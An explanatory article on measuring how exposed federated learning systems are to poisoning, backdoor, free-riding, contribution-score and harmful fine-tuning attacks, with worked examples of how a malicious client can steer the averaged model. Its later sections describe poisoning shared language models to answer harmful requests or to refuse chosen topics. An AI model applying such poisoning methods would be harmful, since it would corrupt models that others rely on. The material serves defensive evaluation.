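# Measuring how exposed federated learning systems are to poisoning, inference and manipulation attacks

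## What is federated learning, and what does its exposure to attack mean?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The server combines the changes and sends the new shared model back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful training data but also the data they would least like to upload. In medicine, the obstacle is more often institutional. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, gives patient records as the classic case, since there are plenty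 of patients in total but their records sit in many health systems that cannot easily pool them.

Keeping the data in place removes only some of the dangers. The server cannot check what a client trained on, so a client can send any update it chooses. The updates also carry information about the data behind them. McMahan and colleagues gave the simple example of a model whose input is a list of which words occur in a text, where the non-zero entries in a client's update show exactly which words the user typed.

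### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a training round into five steps. The server picks some of the available clients, the chosen clients download the current model, each client trains it on local data, the server collects and combines the results, and the server updates the shared model. Phones may be available only when idle, charging and on wi-fi. Training a typical model on phones takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

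In the method called FedAvg, short for Federated Averaging, the server combines results by taking a weighted average. Let $S$ be the set of clients in round $t$, $n_k$ the number of training examples on client $k$, and $w_{t+1}^k$ the parameters that client $k$ returns. The new model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

so a client with twice the data has twice the say. (McMahan and colleagues wrote the sum over all clients. When only some take part, the server has to divide by the examples those clients hold, or the weights no longer add up to one.)

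Suppose the model has a single parameter with a value of 2.0. Client A has 100 examples and returns 2.4, client B has 300 and returns 2.2, and client C has 600 and returns 2.0. The clients' weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the new value is 0.24 + 0.66 + 1.20 = 2.10.

Now suppose A is dishonest and wants the value to be 5. A does not know what B and C will send, but it has the current model and can guess that they will stay close to 2.0. If they do, they will contribute 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 to the average, leaving A to supply the other 3.2. Since A has a weight of 0.1, it must send 32. The server computes 3.20 + 0.66 + 1.20 = 5.06, so the client with the least data has moved the model almost exactly to its target. If the server also trusts the number of examples each client reports, A can claim 9,100 examples, get a weight of 0.91, and reach its target by sending only 5.3.

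The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this model poisoning, as opposed to data poisoning, where the attacker tampers only with training examples. Data poisoning threatens every kind of machine learning, while model poisoning is most common in federated learning, where clients send model updates directly, and in supply chains for ready-made models.

FedSGD is the simpler of the two methods that McMahan and colleagues described. Each client computes one gradient over all its data and sends it to the server. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the client's error fastest. The server averages the gradients with the same weights and takes one step in the opposite direction. In FedAvg, each client takes many such steps itself before it sends anything. For example, a client with 600 examples takes 300 steps if it uses batches of ten and makes five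 passes over the data.

FedAvg's extra local work reduces communication. On a next-word prediction task built from 10 million social media posts, FedSGD needed 820 rounds to reach 10.5% accuracy and FedAvg needed 35. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations* that FedAvg ends with a worse model than FedSGD when clients' data differ, because long local training pulls each client towards its own optimum. However, McMahan and colleagues had earlier found that FedAvg reached higher accuracy on all three of the model types they first tested. The choice also affects security, because a FedSGD update is a single gradient computed on a model the server already has, whereas a FedAvg update is the net result of many steps that the server does not observe.

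Differences between clients in data, computing power or connection are called heterogeneity. McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case by sorting images of handwritten digits so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. One FedAvg configuration needed 1,000 rounds on this data, compared with 179 on shuffled data. Heterogeneity also makes attacks harder to detect, because an honest client with unusual data can send an update that looks as odd as a malicious one.

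### Phones and hospitals

Federations come in two main types. A cross-device federation consists of consumer devices, up to about ten billion by Avent and colleagues' estimate. A server typically picks 50 to 5,000 of them per round and has no lasting identifier for any device. At least 5% of those picked are expected to drop out, and most devices will take part only once. A cross-silo federation consists of two to about a hundred organisations, which are identifiable, nearly always available, and able to join every round.

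Google's Gboard keyboard is the best-known cross-device deployment. According to Xu and Zhang's *Synthetic and federated* (2025), every Gboard language model in production that learns from user data is trained through federated learning with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one user can change what the system releases. The Cancer AI Alliance, a cross-silo deployment, joins four US cancer centres: Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins (Fred Hutch, 2026). Its models are meant to predict how a patient's cancer will progress and which treatments will work. Dana-Farber reports that the platform launched with eight projects, drawing on data from over a million patients. The models train inside each centre's firewall, and only summaries of what they learned leave it, according to GeekWire's *Cancer AI Alliance says new tech platform will speed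 breakthroughs*. In a second US network, described in NCI's *Federated Learning* (2026), the centres share adapters rather than whole models. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that each site trains on top of an existing model.

The type of system affects what a single attacker can do. If four hospitals hold equal amounts of data, each has a quarter of the weight, so a dishonest one must exaggerate its change fourfold to move the average as far as it wants. Among 1,000 phones with equal data, an attacker who controls one phone must exaggerate its change a thousandfold, and that phone may never be selected for another round. But anyone can own a phone, or many phones, while a hospital in a consortium has a contract and a reputation to lose.

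### Where an attacker can stand

What an attacker sees depends on its position in the system. The positions below follow Avent and colleagues, who say they should be considered separately because a system may protect strongly against an attacker in one position and not at all against an attacker in another.

| Position | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Its own data, and the shared model in every round it joins | Its data, its local training and the update it sends |
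| Honest-but-curious server | Every message from every client, in all rounds | Nothing: it follows the protocol and only looks |
| Malicious server | The same messages | The training process, including the model it sends out |
| Analyst or model engineer | Whatever the operator releases, possibly many versions of the model | Nothing in the training itself |
| User of the finished model | The model's answers, or all its parameters if the user has full control of the device | Nothing in the training |

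Xu and Zhang describe Gboard's differential privacy as central, which means it relies on a trusted server. The guarantee therefore protects against people who later hold the model, but by itself it does not stop the server from reading the updates it receives.

Attackers can also intercept a federation's traffic from outside, a position that *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds to the usual ones. Attackers in different positions can work together, and *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) considers clients that collude with each other and with the server to learn about another client's model. A federation that withstands a curious server and a few curious clients acting separately may not withstand them together.

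Secure aggregation is a cryptographic procedure that shows the server the sum of the clients' updates but none of the individual ones. In one common form, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each message then looks random, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. Gascón and Raykova (2026) report in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that Google has deployed two generations of such protocols, but that the need for phones to stay online through several exchanges limited the protocols' use. Their newer protocol needs only one message from each phone. Its first announced use is gathering statistics about Android's safety features, which is simpler than training a model.

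Secure aggregation makes poisoning harder to detect. In the example above, a server that reads each submission can detect that A sent 32 while the others sent about 2. Under secure aggregation, the server can read only the total, so it can't pick out A's submission as an outlier. The total also still reveals some information about the clients, and it reveals more about each one when there are fewer of them.

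### Vulnerability, exposure and risk

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. Raj P V and colleagues note that plain averaging is open to deceitful updates. Every federation that relies on plain averaging has this vulnerability, but knowing that it exists is not enough to determine how much harm it allows.

Exposure is the amount of harm. It depends on three things: a threat model, a deployment and a metric for the outcome. The threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST sorts goals into making the system unusable, making it produce wrong outputs of the attacker's choosing, and extracting private information. Knowledge, in the same scheme, ranges from black-box (the attacker can at most query the model) to white-box (full knowledge of the system, including its defences). The deployment includes the number of clients, their data, the aggregation rule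 and the protections in force. The metric may be points of accuracy lost, or the share of training records an attacker can identify. If $T$ is the set of attacks that the threat model permits, $D$ the deployment and $h$ the harm in the chosen metric, exposure is the worst case:

$$X(T, D, h) = \max_{a \in T} \; h(D, a)$$

A change in any of the three can change the answer. The choice of metric, for example, can hide a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen property, called the trigger. A backdoor can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so an operator who measures only accuracy will find almost no exposure to it, even if the model behaves as the attacker intended every time the trigger appears.

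The threat model matters just as much. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares two attacks in which malicious clients make up 5% of a federation and the server limits the size of each update. Adding 179 fake clients to 3,400 genuine ones lowers accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, while taking over 170 of the 3,400 genuine clients lowers it by 3.03 points. A report that gives only "5% malicious clients" could mean either attack.

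The paper puts the cost of the fake-client attack at 179 dollars and the compromised-client attack at 17,000 dollars, so the cheaper attack does nearly half the damage for about one per cent of the money. Risk is exposure weighted by how likely an attack is and what it costs, and it can rank threats differently from exposure alone. A federation may be very exposed to an attacker who controls a quarter of its clients and still run little risk from one. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) calculates that an attacker would need 250 million Android devices to control a quarter of the clients of an app with about a billion installations, such as Gboard. In a consortium of four hospitals, the attacker would need to control only one hospital to reach the same share.

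### Two kinds of evidence

Nobody can try every attack in $T$, so the exact value of $X$ usually can't be determined. The harm done by an attack that someone has carried out gives a lower bound on $X$, and a proof that covers every attack in $T$ gives an upper bound.

Suppose the server in the three-client example verifies the clients' example counts and forces every returned value into the range from 1.5 to 2.5. A tester acting as A sends 1.6 instead of the honest value, 2.4. The average is then 2.02 instead of 2.10, so the worst-case harm is at least 0.08. There is an upper limit only because the server restricts the range, and this limit can be calculated without an experiment. Two permitted values differ by at most 1.0 and A's weight is 0.1, so A can't shift the average by more than 0.10 in that round, whatever it sends. The true worst case is 0.09, which occurs when A sends 1.5.

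Both kinds of evidence hold only under certain conditions. The tester's 0.08 applies only to the set-up tested, and most published attacks run in simulation, with public data and far fewer clients than a real deployment has. The proof limits how far the parameters can move in one round, but small shifts can add up over thousands of rounds, and the proof does not limit how many answers go wrong. Proofs also hold only against the kinds of attacker they cover. Avent and colleagues describe a privacy guarantee that holds as long as the attacker watches the server without interfering and controls no more than a set fraction of the clients. Against a stronger attacker, a weaker guarantee may remain.

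A failed attack is weak evidence that a system is safe. If the tester had sent 2.3 instead of the honest value of 2.4, the average would have moved by 0.01 and the system would have seemed safe, even though a shift of 0.09 was possible. The result applies only to the attack that was tried. The tester may have used poor settings, not known about a defence they could have worked around, or not thought of a better method. NIST warns that developers adopt most machine learning defences because they appear to work, without a proof, and that new attack techniques may defeat them. Hardware protection has the same problem. Gascón and Raykova note that researchers regularly find new ways to extract information from the secure enclaves in processors, and they expect more to be found. Their own design therefore adds a cryptographic layer that keeps individual contributions hidden even if the enclave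 fails.

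## How is the damage from poisoning and manipulation measured?

Testers commonly measure the damage from poisoning by how much accuracy the shared model loses or how often a backdoor works. But some attacks do harm without making the model's ordinary answers worse. A client can collect a reward for training it never did, take credit that belongs to other clients, or teach a shared chatbot to answer dangerous requests. These attacks need their own measures, which researchers have not yet agreed on.

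### What the attacks change

In label flipping, the attacker puts wrong labels on its own training examples and trains on them as usual. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) list three ways to choose the wrong label: at random, by a rule that changes label $l$ out of $L$ classes to $L - l - 1$, or by relabeling one class as another of the attacker's choice. With the ten digits, the rule relabels every 3 as a 6. Raj P V and colleagues describe a stronger version, which uses as the wrong label the class whose average features are closest to those of the class under attack.

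Flipping the labels of a single class can make a model fail on that class while barely changing its overall accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a model that gets every example of one class wrong loses at most 10 percentage points of overall accuracy. A tester who expects this attack should therefore also report the error rate on the class at risk.

Attackers can also write the update directly. In a sign-flipping attack, the client computes an honest gradient $g$ but sends $-\lambda g$, where $\lambda > 0$ sets the attack's strength. This pushes the model towards higher error. Subtler attacks, such as A Little Is Enough, keep the change within the normal spread of honest updates so that it passes the server's filters. Researchers often call these Byzantine attacks, after the distributed computing term for participants that may behave in any way.

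These attacks are meant to raise the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. Loss can rise without accuracy falling. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 before an attack and 0.6 after it. It still picks the right answer, so its accuracy is unchanged, but its loss on that example (the negative logarithm of the probability) rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to some of its training examples and gives them the label it wants the model to produce. The trigger may be a small patch of pixels or, in an edge-case backdoor, a rare kind of input, such as digits from historical documents for a model trained on modern handwriting. In a distributed backdoor, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, but the attacker later uses the whole pattern, so measuring the attack requires testing the model with the whole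 pattern.

### Accuracy loss

Accuracy loss is the gap between a run without the attack and a run with it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, write it for round $t$ as

$$u_t = a_t - \hat{a}_t$$

where $a_t$ is the accuracy of the normally trained model and $\hat{a}_t$ that of the poisoned one. If the first is 72% and the second 65%, the loss is 7 percentage points. It is also 9.7% of the original accuracy, so a report that says only "a 10% drop" is ambiguous.

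The measured damage also depends on what the malicious clients do in the unattacked run. The natural comparison is a run in which those clients train honestly if the attacker has taken over genuine clients, or a run without them if the attacker has added fake clients with no data. Suppose accuracy is 72% when ten clients train honestly, 71% when they are absent and 65% when they attack. The loss is 7 points compared with honest training and 6 points compared with their absence.

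Training is partly random, so accuracy varies even between runs without an attack. If those runs end between 70% and 74% accuracy, one attacked run that ends at 71% is no evidence of damage. The tester needs several runs with and without the attack, and a drop in accuracy smaller than the normal spread is hard to tell from chance.

### Attack success rate

For a backdoor, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Let $B$ be a set of test inputs whose true class is not the attacker's target class $y^*$, and let $\tau(x)$ be input $x$ with the trigger added. For a model $f$,

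$$\text{ASR}(f) = \frac{\text{number of } x \in B \text{ with } f(\tau(x)) = y^*}{|B|}$$

If $B$ included examples from the target class, and that class were one of ten equally common classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would have a "success rate" of about 10%.

The success rate reveals backdoors that accuracy misses. In a test reported in *SafeLM* (2026), which proposes a defence for federated language models, plain FedAvg kept 98.2% accuracy on clean inputs, but a fixed trigger worked 91.3% of the time. The proposed defence reduced the trigger's success rate to 6.8%, with clean accuracy at 98.0%.

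A high rate does not show that the attack caused all of it, because a clean model may also misclassify some of the triggered inputs. This is a particular danger with edge-case backdoors, since models are often bad at rare inputs anyway. Suppose the attacker wants sevens in old handwriting read as ones, and the tester has 1,000 such sevens. A clean model reads 120 of them as ones, and the attacked model reads 900 as ones. The raw success rate is 90%, but the attack added only

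$$\text{ASR}(f_{\text{attacked}}) - \text{ASR}(f_{\text{clean}}) = 90\% - 12\% = 78 \text{ points}$$

Another correction is to drop the 120 images that the clean model already misclassifies in the attacker's favour. If the attacked model also misclassifies those 120, it has changed the answer on 780 of the remaining 880, or 89%. The subtraction measures the extra harm to users, while this restricted rate measures how reliably the backdoor works on images where it could change the answer. Researchers have not agreed on a form of the correction, and Chen and colleagues' formulas use the uncorrected rate. A careful report gives the rates for both the clean and attacked models so that readers can do either calculation.

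### Averaging over the last tenth of training

Most studies report only the success rate in the last round. Chen and colleagues object that this rate can vary widely from round to round, because learning the backdoor often conflicts with learning the main task. Random client selection adds to the variation. If 5 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 per round, 58% of rounds include no attacker, and honest updates can weaken the backdoor in those rounds.

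Their remedy is to average over the last tenth of training. For a run of $T$ rounds, let $m$ be a tenth of $T$, rounded down. The backdoor measures are then

$$\text{BSA} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T} \text{ASR}_t \qquad\quad \text{BSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T} \left(\text{ASR}_t - \text{BSA}\right)^2}$$

Both metrics have imprecise names. Backdoor specificity accuracy (BSA) is an average success rate, and backdoor specificity variance (BSV) is a standard deviation, because its formula takes a square root. The published BSA formula also contains an error. In a run of 100 rounds, it adds the eleven values from round 90 to round 100 and divides by ten, so a backdoor that always works would score 110%. The version above corrects this by starting one round later.

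Chen and colleagues treat accuracy loss in the same way and add a pair of measures for the main task during a backdoor attack.

| Measure | What it records over the last tenth of training | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| BSA | Average success rate of the backdoor | High |
| BSV | Round-to-round spread of that rate | Low |
| BDA | Average accuracy loss from a Byzantine attack | High |
| BDV | Round-to-round spread of that loss | Low |
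| ACC | Average main-task accuracy during a backdoor attack | Close to normal |
| ACCV | Round-to-round spread of that accuracy | Close to normal |

Suppose a run lasts 100 rounds and the backdoor's success rates in the last ten are 30, 90, 20, 85, 25, 90, 30, 80, 25 and 95%. A study that reports only the final round would give a success rate of 95%. BSA is the mean of the ten rates, 57%, and BSV is the square root of their mean squared distance from 57, about 31 points. A reader who took BSV for a variance because of its name would take the square root again, get a standard deviation of 5.6 points, and think the attack far steadier than it is.

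Which figure matters depends on how the operator chooses the model to release. If it always releases the final one, the relevant figure is that model's 95% backdoor success rate, not the 57% average across the ten rounds. If training may stop at any of the ten rounds, 57% is the right expectation, but it doesn't show how widely the models vary. Half of them have a success rate of 80% or more, and the other half 30% or less. A backdoor that worked 57% of the time in every round would have the same BSA but a BSV of zero. An operator concerned with the worst case should consider both the average and the highest rate among the models it might release.

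ACC is also useful only when compared with its value in an unattacked run. BDA subtracts the attacked run from an unattacked one, but ACC is just the accuracy of the attacked model, so an ACC of 70% could be normal or a serious loss. ACCV needs the same comparison because accuracy can fluctuate without any attacker when clients hold very different data. With that comparison, both metrics can expose a clumsy attack. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, one backdoor with a high BSA came with a collapse in main-task accuracy.

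BSV measures how much one run fluctuates near its end. It does not measure how much the result would change if training were repeated with a different starting model and different clients selected. That requires repeated runs, as accuracy loss does. Of the six measures, BDA and BDV have been used least. Chen and colleagues built them into their test framework, TFLlib, but left the results for Byzantine attacks out of the paper because those results were incomplete.

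### Free-riding

A free-rider joins a federation and receives the shared model without doing any real training. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) was the first paper to treat this as an attack. It describes a client that has no data and makes up updates to earn a reward or the right to use the final model. The harm is therefore the value of what the free-rider receives without earning it, and it falls on the honest clients.

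The simplest free-rider sends back the model it has just received. A server can easily catch this, because the client's update is exactly zero, so a more careful free-rider adds random noise that looks like the result of training. It can also resend the change between the last two shared models. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, worked out what the first two methods do to the model. If the free-riders' share of the total declared examples is $s$, the honest clients' average has a weight of only $1 - s$, and the rest of the new model is a copy of the old one:

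$$w_{t+1} = (1-s)\, w_{t+1}^{\text{honest}} + s\, w_t$$

Suppose the model has one parameter, now at 2.0, and the honest clients always return 3.0. Without free-riders, it reaches 3.0 in one round. If free-riders have half the weight, it goes to 2.5, then 2.75, and has covered 90% of the distance after four rounds. If they have nine tenths of the weight, that takes 22 rounds. In both cases the model still approaches 3.0, but more slowly. Fraboni and colleagues prove that this holds on average for FedAvg under simplifying assumptions, including that honest training would converge and that each client's loss curve is roughly a parabola near its minimum.

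They then tested it with five honest clients, on images and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. They added one, five or 45 free-riders, each of which claimed as many examples as the average honest client. To learn how much honest results vary, they also trained the Shakespeare model 30 times without free-riders, each from a different starting point. Even with 45 free-riders among 50 clients, final accuracy stayed within the spread of those 30 runs, but the loss fell so slowly that training could not finish in a reasonable number of rounds. The slowdown did not show in the accuracy because the honest model had reached its final accuracy early and hardly improved with further training.

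Neither figure measures what the free-riders gained. If this federation had divided a payment by the number of examples each client declared, the 45 free-riders would have taken 90% of the money with no detectable loss of accuracy. The baseline also makes the free-riders look less harmful, because Fraboni and colleagues compared the result with a federation of only the five honest clients. The model might have been much better if the other 45 had brought the data they claimed to have. This may be why *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) says that free-riders lower the quality of the model even though training usually still converges.

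Later work mostly measures how well a server can detect free-riders. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) tests a detector on four datasets and five types of attack, including clients that start honestly and stop training later. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) looks for clients whose contribution scores are outliers. With one free-rider among five clients, it identifies the free-rider with high accuracy from the middle of training onwards. An operator could use such results to estimate how long a free-rider would go undetected, but not how much reward it would collect in that time. There is no accepted metric for that amount. The most direct one would be the total reward paid to clients that did no training, which can be calculated only after the operator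 has decided how to pay clients.

### Inflated contribution scores

Some federations need to know how much each client has contributed, for example to divide the profits. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) cite MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project in which rival pharmaceutical companies trained models together. The server gives each client a score, and a client can try to manipulate the scoring to raise its own score or lower a competitor's.

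The simplest score is leave-one-out: the value of the model built from everyone's updates, minus its value without this client's. The Shapley value, from game theory, instead averages what a client adds to every possible group of the others. With $K$ clients and $v(G)$ the value of the model that group $G$ would produce, client $k$ receives a sum over every group $G$ that does not include it:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{G \not\ni k} \frac{|G|!\,(K-1-|G|)!}{K!}\,\bigl[\,v(G \cup \{k\}) - v(G)\,\bigr]$$

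Suppose two hospitals hold almost the same data. The untrained model is 50% accurate, either hospital alone would bring it to 70%, and together they reach 72%. Leave-one-out gives each hospital 2 points, because accuracy would fall only from 72% to 70% without it. The Shapley value averages the 20 points a hospital adds when it joins first and the 2 it adds when it joins second, so each gets 11, and the two shares sum to the full gain of 22. Calculating exact Shapley values takes a lot of computation because it requires the accuracy for every possible group of clients, and ten clients form 1,024 groups. Servers therefore use approximations, or score each client by how closely its update resembles the combined one.

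Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, exploit that resemblance. Their attacker tries to guess the next combined update and sends the guess as its own. If $g_{t-1}$ is the last combined update and $w_t - w_{t-1}$ the last change in the model, the guess is

$$\hat{g}_t = g_{t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $H_t$ estimates how the update changes as the model moves. The attacker can compute this from the last few shared models. On one image task this took 0.004 seconds per round, compared with 1.10 seconds for real training. In the standard set-up the attacker never trains on its own data at all, so it is a free-rider that also gets a high score.

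Xu and colleagues measured an attack's success by the attacker's share of all contribution scores, summed over all rounds, and by how many places it rose in the ranking. In one experiment, ten clients with different amounts of data trained an image classifier for 60 rounds, and the attacker was the client that scored lowest when it behaved honestly. The attack raised its share from 0.045 to 0.196 and moved it from last place to first. The model's accuracy was 71.03% without the attack and 70.90% with it. If the federation had divided 1,000 dollars by score, the attacker would have received 196 dollars instead of 45. On the same image dataset, five detection methods each did worse than random guessing at finding the attacker.

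The same attack can look minor on one measure and severe on the other. With equal data and another scoring method, the attacker's share rose only from 0.099 to 0.105, but the attacker again moved from last place to first. It would gain 6 dollars in every 1,000 if the federation pays in proportion to the score, but would take the whole prize if only the best contributor is rewarded. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) proposes a third measure, the contribution inflation factor, which is the attackers' total score with manipulation divided by their total without it. The factor is about 4.4 and 1.06 for Xu and colleagues' two cases.

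Relative increases in a client's score become unreliable when its honest score is close to zero, as Pejo and colleagues' results show. In an experiment with five clients on ADULT, a standard table of personal records, they gave an attacker the server's entire validation set and the other clients' updates, and let it compute the update that would raise its own score the most. When the clients' data were similar, the attack raised the attacker's score by 236% under an approximate Shapley method and by 2,120% under leave-one-out, but the absolute increases were similar, at 0.0044 and 0.0037. When the clients' data differed, the Shapley-type score rose by only 39%, but the absolute increase was more than four times as large, at 0.0198. A report should give the scores before and after the attack, from which readers can work out the relative increase.

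Whether this counts as an attack is debatable. The update that earned the highest score often also improved the model, and Pejo and colleagues concede that the client deserved its higher score by the federation's agreed standard. But the client used knowledge of the validation set to earn that score, so the score no longer reflects the worth of its data. Their second attack, which lowers a competitor's score, is easier to condemn and to detect. It needed only 1 to 3% of the validation set, but it lowered the attacker's own score more than the victim's, and repeating it visibly damaged the model.

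All of these figures measure a change in the score. A federation would like to know how far the score is from the client's true value, but there is no agreed true value to compare with. Even the exact Shapley value depends on the test data and on what the federation chooses to count as valuable. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that the scores are uncertain even without an attack, because both the approximations and the training are partly random. In Pejo and colleagues' honest runs, the client with half the data went from the lowest Shapley-type score of the five clients to the highest, from 0.187 to 0.215, when the server switched from FedAvg to a related method, FedProx. The scores varied by about 0.03 between repeated runs, so the whole reversal could be chance.

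Defences against poisoning can distort the scores too. In a test with one label-flipping client, the server used an aggregation rule called Zeno, which drops the updates that do worst on trusted data. The Shapley-type method then gave the attacker the highest average score of the five clients, though the margin was again smaller than the normal variation. Pejo and colleagues attribute this to Zeno making the attacker's updates nearly harmless, which left little for the scoring method to penalise.

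Secure aggregation makes honest scoring even harder. Computing a leave-one-out score requires subtracting a client's update from the total, but under secure aggregation only that client knows its update. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that each client would then have to calculate and report its own score. An attacker could simply report a higher score than it calculated.

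### Harmful fine-tuning of a shared language model

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a language model on instructions paired with good answers. A malicious client can instead train on harmful instructions paired with answers that comply with them. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no trigger, because the attacker wants the model to help anyone who makes a dangerous request. The natural metric is the rate of harmful answers to a fixed set of such requests.

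Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, tested a poisoning attack with ten clients, three of them malicious. Each client held 500 examples, and the server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds to fine-tune Llama2-7B. The honest clients used real chatbot conversations, and the attackers had another language model write their harmful examples. They then gave the finished model a standard set of harmful requests and judged its answers by searching for set phrases, by using a language model trained to classify answers as safe or unsafe, and by using a reward model that predicts how people would rate the answer. They also tested a repair, in which the server fine-tunes the finished model on 1,000 examples of safe and helpful answers.

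| Measure (higher is better) | No attack | Attack | Attack, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, by phrase search | 82.88% | 43.27% | 78.08% |
| Safe answers, by judge model | 66.15% | 11.35% | 83.08% |
| Reward model's score | −1.72 | −3.62 | −0.96 |
| Helpfulness on ordinary requests | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.18 |

The judge model rated 34% of answers harmful before the attack and 89% after it, while helpfulness did not change. An operator who tested only ordinary requests would have noticed nothing. As with backdoors, the damage is the increase, here 55 percentage points, because the model was already giving many harmful answers before the attack.

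All three safety measures show that the attack did great harm, but they differ on how much and on whether the repaired model is safer than one that was never attacked. Phrase search rates the repaired model slightly less safe, while the judge model and the reward model both rate it clearly safer. There is no accepted judge, so a harmful-answer rate means little without the name of the judge and the set of requests. Attacks also reduce safety in newer models. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that making 20% of clients malicious significantly reduced the safety of Llama3.1-8B, with a similar trend for Qwen2.5-7B.

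Some researchers count refusals instead of judging answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers fine-tuning in general, defines the attack success rate as one minus the refusal rate. This takes little computation, but it counts every answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even a useless or harmless one. It also cannot detect damage to a model that hardly ever refused before the attack, as models without safety training typically don't.

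Refusals can even be the attacker's goal. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients train the shared model to refuse questions on a topic they choose, and the refusal rate on that topic rises with the share of malicious clients. If refusals were counted as safe behavior, this attack would look like an improvement. To detect it, a tester has to ask harmless questions on many topics and compare the refusal rate on each topic with that of a model trained without the malicious clients.

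## How much damage can a realistic number of malicious clients do?

Many published attacks work only if malicious clients take part in most training rounds. A real attacker may not manage that, because it controls only some of the clients and the server chooses which ones take part. Researchers disagree about how many clients an attacker could realistically control and how much harm those clients could do.

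### How often the server picks an attacker

Suppose $M$ of a federation's $N$ clients are malicious, and the server picks $n$ clients at random for each round. The number of malicious clients in a round, $X$, follows the hypergeometric distribution, the standard formula for drawing without replacement:

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{M}{x}\binom{N-M}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Here $\binom{N}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ clients from $N$.

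Chen and colleagues give two examples of how much some attacks demand. In both, the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round. One attack needs at least four malicious clients in a round, with 99% probability, and they calculate that the attacker must control at least 71 of the 100. The exact number is 69, because the chance of getting three or fewer is then

$$\frac{\binom{31}{10} + 69\binom{31}{9} + \binom{69}{2}\binom{31}{8} + \binom{69}{3}\binom{31}{7}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.9\%$$

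With 68 malicious clients it is 1.1%, which is slightly too high. The figure of 71 comes from the binomial distribution, which assumes the server could pick the same client twice. The correction hardly weakens the point, since nobody expects an attacker to control two thirds of a federation.

The other example needs a bigger correction. Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack that lasts five rounds in a row at 0.001%. That is $0.1^5$, the chance that the server picks one given client in five given rounds. An attacker who controls ten clients needs only one of them in each round. The chance that a round includes none of the ten is

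$$\frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.33$$

so the chance of at least one in each of five given rounds is $(1 - 0.33)^5$, or about 13%. The attacker does not have to name the five rounds in advance, either. If it simply waits for a run of five, the run will be complete after about 20 rounds on average. An attacker with a single client would wait for more than 100,000 rounds.

Over a whole training run of $T$ rounds, the expected number of times that the server picks a malicious client is

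$$E = \frac{M}{N} \times n \times T$$

If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 clients per round for 500 rounds, the attacker can expect to send 2.5 updates. Those client and round counts are the low ends of the ranges that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives for training on phones. At the high ends, 5,000 clients per round for 10,000 rounds, the attacker can expect to send 5,000 updates. The malicious share is therefore hard to interpret without the number of clients per round and the number of rounds.

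### The 2021 case for robustness

Early studies of untargeted poisoning, which aims to make the model worse on all inputs, assumed very powerful attackers. *Back to the Drawing Board*, by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, was a turning point because it asked which of these attackers could exist in a production system. It sorted attackers by whether they change data or updates, whether they can see the shared model, and whether they act once or repeatedly. Of the eight combinations, the paper kept two as practical:

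- **Data poisoning.** The attacker changes the training examples on some devices once, before training starts, and never sees the model. It does not have to break into the app, so the paper allows it up to 0.1% of clients.
- **Model poisoning.** The attacker breaks into devices, sees the model whenever the server picks one of them, and writes the updates itself. This is harder, so the paper allows it up to 0.01% of clients.

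The paper rejected the other six because they are wasteful or self-contradictory. For example, an attacker who has broken into a phone has no reason to change only its data, and one who can't see the model can't keep adapting the data to it.

| Setting | Earlier studies | Practical range, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Total clients | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion devices, or 2 to 100 organisations |
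| Clients per round | All | A small fraction of devices, or all organisations |
| Malicious share | 20 to 50% | Up to 0.1% for data poisoning, up to 0.01% for model poisoning |
| Poisoned examples per malicious client | About as many as an honest client holds | Up to 100 times as many |

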